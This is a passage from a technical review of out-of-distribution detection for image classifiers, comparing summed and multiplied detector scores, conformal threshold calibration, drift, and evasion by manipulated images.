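Hidden tuning of the dictionary size could not have improved the results much either, since choosing the best size for each classifier would have raised near-OOD AUROC by only 0.23 points on average.

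### Against the best single detector

A developer who can pick any detector will care more about whether the sum beats the best one available than about how much the new score improves a poor one. The table compares the sum of normalised Mahalanobis and the new score, Shin and Kim's example combination, with the best single detector. Figures are AUROC in per cent, and "best single" is the highest AUROC among the 18 detectors in that column.

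| Classifier | Near-OOD, best single | Near-OOD, sum | Far-OOD, best single | Far-OOD, sum | All five datasets, best single | All five datasets, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 80.07 | 81.09 | 93.29 | 92.26 | 87.92 | 87.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.17 | 78.23 | 95.74 | 95.45 | 88.71 | 88.56 |
| Swin-T | 79.70 | 80.86 | 93.67 | 93.00 | 87.77 | 88.14 |

The sum scores 0.1 to 1.2 points higher than the best single detector on near-OOD images and 0.3 to 1.0 points lower on far-OOD images. Over all five datasets, the two are roughly level.

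This is a harsh test because it compares the sum with the best single detector, chosen in hindsight. On ResNet-50 that detector is ASH, which does very badly on both transformers. Normalised Mahalanobis alone is a fairer baseline, since it would be a sensible choice before seeing the results. Compared with it, the sum loses 0.1 points over all five datasets on ViT-B/16 and gains 0.4 on Swin-T and 1.6 on ResNet-50.

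Choosing which scores to combine after seeing the results would also improve the sum's performance. Adding the new score to ASH on ResNet-50 gives a near-OOD AUROC of 81.3%, more than three points above any single detector, while far-OOD AUROC falls by only 0.1 points.

### ComboOOD loses to a component but wins on average

Rajasekaran and colleagues report results for ComboOOD's nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis components separately, so readers can see when the sum beats the better component. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The last column comes from Yang and colleagues, who reran ComboOOD for their own comparison.

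| OOD data | Mahalanobis alone | KNN alone | ComboOOD | ComboOOD, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 68.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 76.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 73.7 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 80.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 60.4 | 82.4 | 77.7 | 81.5 |
| House numbers | 98.8 | 84.2 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Textures | 89.6 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 92.3 |
| Places | 69.2 | 79.4 | 77.9 | 76.2 |
| Average | 76.6 | 81.7 | 83.5 | 84.1 |

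In the original results, ComboOOD beats both of its components on only one of the six datasets, but it has a higher average than either. KNN is almost 15 points behind Mahalanobis on house numbers, and Mahalanobis is 22 points behind KNN on digits, while ComboOOD is never more than five points behind the better of the two. Its advantage here comes almost entirely from avoiding the large losses caused by choosing the wrong detector.

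Rajasekaran and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet as ID data. Across all 24 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, the sum beat both components in 13, tied with the better one in two and lost to it in nine. On CIFAR-100, ComboOOD's average near-OOD AUROC was 78.8%, compared with 80.2% for KNN alone, although they describe ComboOOD as accurate for both near-OOD and far-OOD data.

The improvements over KNN were statistically significant on most datasets under McNemar's test, which compares the mistakes that two detectors make on the same images. The test accounts for chance in the choice of images but not for differences between trained networks. It also compares yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't directly test a difference in AUROC.

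Rajasekaran and colleagues found a larger practical gain on scanned documents, where KNN misclassified 79 of 500 test images and ComboOOD only 39.

The independent rerun mostly reproduced the original results. Its figures are within four points of the originals on every dataset and 0.6 points higher on average. It also reproduced the near-OOD losses. Yang and colleagues measured 77.1% and 81.2% for KNN on the two near-OOD sets, about a point above ComboOOD on each.

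ComboOOD did less well on ImageNet, where its average with ViT-B/16 was 71.2% using 1% of the training data, compared with 87.7% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Using 10% of the data raised the ImageNet average to 83.2%, almost as high as using all of it, so most of the drop was due to the small calibration set rather than the transformer.

Yang and colleagues attribute ComboOOD's drop to hubness in its nearest-neighbour component, which had an AUROC of 36% on ViT-B/16. Their other results don't fit this explanation well. With 10% of the data, KNN on its own was still at 37.0%, yet ComboOOD had almost fully recovered. The neighbour search inside ComboOOD may have used different settings, or the Mahalanobis term may have caused the drop. The lack of standardisation may also have contributed by letting the weights of the two terms shift.

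### A product of six scores

Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiplies scores instead of adding them. The ensemble, MME for short, has six factors:

- the confidence score from SCALE
- ViM, as a penalty inside the same exponential as SCALE
- fDBD, which measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes
- a score based on principal component analysis
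- a score for closeness to the nearest class mean
- an agreement factor, which is 2 if the nearest class mean and the classifier's logits give the same label and 1 if they don't

Rakotoarivony's product is high for normal inputs. Its negative logarithm is an anomaly score that ranks images in the same order of suspicion:

$$s_{\text{MME}} = v_{\text{ViM}} - c_{\text{SCALE}} - \log c_{\text{fDBD}} - \log c_{\text{PCA}} - \log c_{\text{mean}} - \log c_{\text{agree}} .$$

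Written this way, MME sums its terms without converting them to z-scores, so the spread of each term determines its weight. A disagreement between the two labels adds $\log 2 = 0.69$ to the anomaly score. How much that matters depends on the units of the other five terms.

Rakotoarivony offers a proof that the product separates ID from OOD data at least as well as the best single score. He defines separation as the difference between the two means, without accounting for the spread around them, so the proof doesn't guarantee better detection.

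A small example that meets all of its assumptions shows the problem. It keeps the original sign, so a higher score means a more normal image. Score A is always 3 for ID images and 2 for OOD images, which gives a perfect AUROC. Score B is noise, equally likely to be 1 or 3 for any image. Their product averages 6 for ID images and 4 for OOD images, so the difference in means doubles from 1 to 2. But an ID image with a product of 3 (3 × 1) ranks below an OOD image with a product of 6 (2 × 3), and AUROC falls to 75%.

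The experiments are more persuasive than the proof, partly because they compare MME with strong single detectors rather than weak ones. The table gives averages over four OOD datasets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR. BiT is a large convolutional network.

| Network, ID data | Best single AUROC | MME AUROC | Best single FPR95 | MME FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ImageNet | 92.9 (ASH) | 94.1 | 33.2 (ASH) | 27.6 |
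| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 94.2 (VRA) | 94.3 | 27.1 (VRA) | 26.1 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.6 (ViM) | 96.9 | 16.5 (ViM) | 15.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.0 (ViM) | 92.5 | 38.4 (ViM) | 29.0 |

MME has the best average in every row, with substantial FPR95 gains on BiT and CIFAR-100. On ViT-B/16 its lead is tiny and comes entirely from Textures, where it is 2.1 points ahead of VRA, a method that clips and reshapes feature values much as ReAct does. VRA alone has a higher AUROC than MME on the other three datasets, by up to 1.1 points.

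The VRA baseline on BiT also needs checking, because its figures match ReAct's to two decimal places on all four datasets and both metrics, although the two methods' figures differ on ViT-B/16. This could be a copying error, or Rakotoarivony may have used settings under which VRA does the same thing as ReAct. If VRA should have scored higher, MME's lead on BiT could shrink.

The main results support using several detectors together, but they aren't evidence for multiplying scores over adding them, because they don't compare the product with a standardised sum of the same scores.

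### How much does the benchmark itself matter?

The choice of pretrained network can matter far more than the choice of combination rule. With ViT-B/16 as the classifier, ImageNet as ID data and iNaturalist as OOD data, the energy score has an AUROC of 79.3% in Shin and Kim's experiments and 98.7% in Rakotoarivony's. Both networks have the same named architecture, so the gap is most likely due to different training. Adding a second detector could raise the AUROC by up to 20.7 percentage points in Shin and Kim's setup, but by at most 1.3 in Rakotoarivony's.

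The same gap makes it risky to compare gains across papers. PLUS improved the energy score's result on iNaturalist by 9.7 points with Shin and Kim's network, but no combination could gain more than 1.3 points with Rakotoarivony's network.

The 126 improvements in the PLUS experiments are also not fully independent, because all 18 detectors received the same new score and were tested on the same seven networks and the same two near-OOD datasets. If that score happens to work well on SSB-hard and NINCO, it will improve the results of nearly every detector. Consistent gains on seven different architectures make it unlikely that one lucky training run explains the result, but they don't show that the gains would carry over to other ID data. Shin and Kim leave smaller datasets to future work, so the experiments don't cover the CIFAR-100 classifiers on which both *CORE* and ComboOOD did worse than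 one of their own components on near-OOD images.

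## How is the summed score turned into an alarm, and what can break it?

Most of the experiments above report AUROC, which needs no threshold, but a deployed detector needs one. A threshold that suits a single z-score doesn't suit the sum. Each z-score has a variance of 1 on ID inputs, but the sum of two has a variance of $2(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. If the scores are normal, each exceeds 1.645 on 5% of ID inputs. Applying the same threshold to the sum would give false alarms on 12% of ID inputs if the scores are uncorrelated, and on 17% if their correlation is 0.5.

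### Why a formula is not enough

The threshold of 2.33 used in earlier examples is correct only when $\rho = 0$. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, it gives a false-alarm rate of 9.0%, and the correct threshold is 2.85.

The shape of the distribution can cause a similar error. The table gives the actual false-alarm rate, in per cent, when a developer calculates the threshold by assuming two uncorrelated normal scores but the actual scores don't fit that assumption. The exponential scores have their long tails on the anomalous side.

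| Target | Normal scores, ρ = 0.5 | Independent exponential scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The relative error grows as the target false-alarm rate gets lower. At a target of 0.1%, the exponential scores produce almost 13 times as many false alarms as planned. Measuring the correlation would correct the errors in the middle column but not those in the last one.

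Gursoy and Mansard measured rank correlations of 0.71, 0.85 and 0.89 between TriScore's three signals, using ResNet-50 on ordinary images. If those signals were normally distributed, a threshold that flags 5% of in-distribution images when the three scores are independent would flag about 16%.

### Setting the threshold on held-out images

The remedy is to run the complete detector, with all its constants frozen, on ID inputs that played no part in building it. The developer sorts the resulting sums and reads off the threshold. For $n$ held-out inputs and a target false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the threshold as the $k$-th smallest sum, where

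$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

With 1,000 held-out inputs and a 5% target, 1,001 × 0.95 is 950.95, which rounds up to 951. The threshold is the 951st smallest sum, which leaves 49 sums above it.

The guarantee requires new ID inputs to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the held-out and new inputs is equally likely. A new ID input is therefore equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible positions among the held-out sums. Fifty of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 50/1,001, or just under 5%. This holds for any correlation between the scores and any shape of distribution.

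However, the 5% is an average over all the held-out sets the developer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a company with one expensive dataset may get an unlucky one, and its false-alarm rate will then stay too high for as long as it uses that threshold.

With 1,000 held-out inputs and a 5% target, the actual false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 50 and 951. It lies between 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of held-out sets and exceeds the target for almost half of them. Reehorst and Schniter address this problem for combined scores with a stricter procedure, which raises the threshold enough to keep the rate at or below the target with a chosen probability. For a probability of 90%, the threshold moves from the 951st to the 960th smallest sum.

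The next table applies their formula to three sample sizes, with a 5% target. All rates are percentages.

| Held-out inputs | Range of actual rates for 95% of held-out sets | Average rate, ordinary threshold | Average rate, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 to 9.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 to 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

With a small sample, the extra assurance noticeably reduces detection. If OOD inputs shift two uncorrelated scores by 2 standard deviations each, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2% cuts detection from 88% to 78%.

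Reehorst and Schniter set the thresholds in their own experiments on the test images, so those results don't test the procedure. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) provides a check using a different detector, which looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. With 100 calibration images, its false-alarm rate was 5.25%, with a standard deviation of 2.00 points; the beta distribution predicts 2.1 points.

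The overall false-alarm rate can be correct while the rates for different groups of inputs vary widely. Suppose half the images come from a camera with 1% false alarms and half from one with 9%. The overall rate is 5%, but people who use the second camera get nine times as many false alarms as people who use the first. If the second camera's share grows to 90%, the overall rate rises to 8.2%, although neither camera has changed. Setting a separate threshold for each camera would fix both problems, but each threshold would need its own held-out set.

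The guarantee also applies to one input at a time. An operator who wants to know whether a batch contains any OOD inputs could combine the inputs' p-values with Fisher's rule, but these p-values aren't independent, because they all depend on the same held-out calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that with a large calibration set and a batch three times its size, a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

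### What to keep in the log

An operator who sees only a sum of 3.49 can't tell what kind of anomaly to look for. In the worked example for *CORE*, the OOD image reached that sum with an energy z-score of 0.49 and a membership z-score of 3.00. The classifier was fairly confident about the label, but the residual pointed in an unusual direction, which could mean an unfamiliar object that resembles a known class. An image with the two z-scores swapped would have the same sum, but its logits would be weak and its residual ordinary, so it could be a poor photograph of a familiar object.

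Keeping the component z-scores for every input, not just the flagged ones, also lets the operator find cases of masking. An image with z-scores of 3 and −1 has a sum of 2, which is below the alarm threshold, so it would not appear in a list of alarms. Storing the raw scores as well lets the developer recompute the z-scores later with new means and standard deviations. For two detectors, this adds only a few numbers per input.

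However, a high component score doesn't establish why an image was flagged. TriScore's boundary signal, which responds to fragile predictions, is also high for ordinary images that are hard for the classifier. On clean ImageNet images, it separated the classifier's mistakes from its correct predictions with an AUROC of 74% to 81%.

Operators who see the component scores may also set an alarm on each one, which increases the total number of false alarms. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) sets a separate 5% threshold for each of three detectors and notes that this doesn't control their joint error rate. For two independent normal scores, 5% alarms on each score and on their sum would together flag 11% of ID inputs. The developer can keep the total at 5% by calibrating these three alarms together, but each must then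 be stricter.

### When normal inputs change

A guarantee based on old inputs stops applying when new inputs are not exchangeable with them. This can happen when lighting changes, a factory replaces its camera, or a service attracts users who upload different kinds of pictures. The stored means and standard deviations then describe inputs the detector no longer receives.

Suppose two uncorrelated normal scores have a threshold of 2.33 on their sum, and new lighting raises the mean of one score by one standard deviation. The sum now averages 1 on ID inputs, so the false-alarm rate is

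$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.33 - 1}{\sqrt 2}\right) = 17.4\% .$$

A system that checks 10,000 ordinary images a day would go from 500 false alarms to about 1,740. A detector that used only the affected score would have a higher false-alarm rate, 26%, because adding the stable score dilutes the drift, just as it dilutes a real anomaly.

Drift in the opposite direction is harder to notice. If one score's mean falls by one standard deviation, false alarms drop to 0.9%, which looks like an improvement. But if the same change also lowers that score on OOD inputs, the detection rate for inputs that used to shift both scores by 2 standard deviations falls from 88% to 68%.

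Logging each component's z-scores can reveal drift before it shows in the false-alarm count. The average of 1,000 z-scores has a standard error of about 0.03, so an upward shift of 0.1 in one component's mean should be visible. The same shift would raise the expected number of false alarms only from 50 to 58 per 1,000, which is within normal variation.

*A Gentle Introduction* bounds the effect of drift using $\epsilon$, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. With a large calibration set, the false-alarm rate is at most about $\alpha + 2\epsilon$. This bound is useful only when the drift is small. In the lighting example, $\epsilon$ for the summed score is 0.28, so the bound allows up to 60% false alarms, while the actual rate is 17.4%.

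A threshold can become unsuitable even when detection remains good. *SpecGuard* (2026), which looks for backdoors (hidden triggers) in language models, found that its normal readings differed between tasks such as maths, coding and summarisation. Its AUROC was still 87.4% on summaries, the hardest of these tasks for the detector. *A Few Large Shifts* found that false alarms stayed near the 5% target when images had mild changes in brightness and contrast, but that severe pixelation and noise produced too many. Setting a new threshold on images from each new condition brought all five false-alarm rates back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

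Resetting the threshold may not be enough for a summed score, because drift can also change how much each score contributes to the sum. Suppose the new lighting doubles the spread of score A, while OOD inputs still shift both scores by 2 on the old scale. Resetting only the threshold brings the false-alarm rate back to 5%, but the detector then catches 56% of OOD inputs. Recomputing the standard deviations before setting the threshold raises this to 68%.

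*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) provides evidence that the spread matters. Across 96 settings, thresholds set on training data for a 10% false-alarm target gave 19.4% false alarms on test data, while thresholds set on held-out test inputs gave 10.0%. Correcting the features' means closed none of the gap, because their variances had changed. Correcting both means and variances closed about 75% of it. Some of the gap, which Balachandran calls drift, may come from calibrating on the same data used to fit the detector.

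Developers could recalibrate automatically on a rolling window of recent inputs, but the window may contain OOD inputs. A rise of 0.1 in a component's mean z-score could come from new lighting, or from one input in thirty being OOD with a z-score around 3.

Balachandran proves that unlabelled data can't always distinguish harmless drift from OOD inputs. In the worst case, a rule that keeps false alarms at 10% under harmless drift can detect at most 69% of OOD inputs when they make up 5% of the stream. Some detectors update themselves by storing inputs they classify as OOD. In tests where OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored inputs were actually ID, and average AUROC fell by 16 points. Having people check a sample of recent inputs before recalibrating is slower, but it supplies the labels that automatic methods lack.

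### Deliberately manipulated inputs

Someone who alters an input to avoid detection can evade a plain sum by lowering only the score that is easiest to change. If an input has two z-scores of 3, their sum is 6, and lowering either one by 3.7 brings the sum below the threshold of 2.33. A strict OR would still flag the input because the other score remains at 3. The clipped sum would also flag it, because it ignores negative z-scores.

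The table shows where combining TriScore's signals helped on each of Gursoy and Mansard's four ImageNet classifiers. The figures are AUROC in per cent, averaged over the ten kinds of manipulation, all of which targeted the classifier rather than the detector. "Consistency" is the signal based on flipping and cropping the image, and the "gate" is the adaptive weighting.

| Classifier | Energy | Boundary | Consistency | Equal-weight average | Gate |
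|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 62.1 |
| RegNet | 70.3 | 65.4 | 53.5 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 55.5 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Swin-T | 59.4 | 63.7 | 49.5 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Average | 61.0 | 63.2 | 55.4 | 61.9 | 65.8 |

The equal-weight average, which is equivalent to the sum, beats the best single signal only on ViT-B/16. Across all four classifiers, it is 1.3 points worse than the boundary signal alone. The consistency signal performs at chance on Swin-T, so giving it a third of the weight adds mostly noise. Averaging only the other two signals raises the overall figure from 61.9% to 64.0%.

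The gate does better, beating each individual signal on three classifiers. On ResNet-50, where energy is weak, it is still 3.3 points behind the boundary signal. The gate was the best way to combine these three signals, but another combination in the study scored higher. Gursoy and Mansard also combined KNN, MSP and GEN (an entropy-based score) by averaging z-scores, by gating and by aggregating ranks. Rank aggregation worked best for that trio and reached 66.8%. The two combinations differ in their detectors as well as their rule, so this result doesn't show that rank aggregation would have improved TriScore. KNN also made the trio slow. In a timing test, KNN alone took 5.8 times as long as TriScore.

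The gate's advantage disappears at a practical threshold. The figures below are the percentages of manipulated images detected with 5% false alarms.

| Classifier | Best single signal | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.3 (consistency) | 13.2 |
| RegNet | 16.9 (energy) | 10.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 8.3 (boundary) | 6.4 |
| Swin-T | 10.2 (boundary) | 6.8 |

Gursoy and Mansard describe the gate as comparable to the best single signal here, but on RegNet its detection rate is 6.4 percentage points lower. They are right that the best signal differs between classifiers and that a developer wouldn't know in advance which one it is. Even so, a detector that flags 6.4% of manipulated images and 5% of normal ones is close to useless for detecting manipulation.

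When the manipulation targeted both the classifier and TriScore, 86% to 99% of images were misclassified and also went undetected, depending on the classifier. When it targeted only the classifier, the share ranged from 16% on Swin-T to 77% on ResNet-50. The Swin-T figure is hard to reconcile with the 6.8% detection rate above, unless that manipulation often failed to change the label or was much easier to detect than most of the ten.

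Gursoy and Mansard didn't run the detector-aware test on the equal-weight average, so it is unclear whether the gate is any harder to evade than a plain sum. Several standard single scores, including energy and MSP, missed at least 99% of the same images. A threshold set on held-out data can't prevent these misses, because it guarantees a limit only on false alarms, not on missed anomalies.
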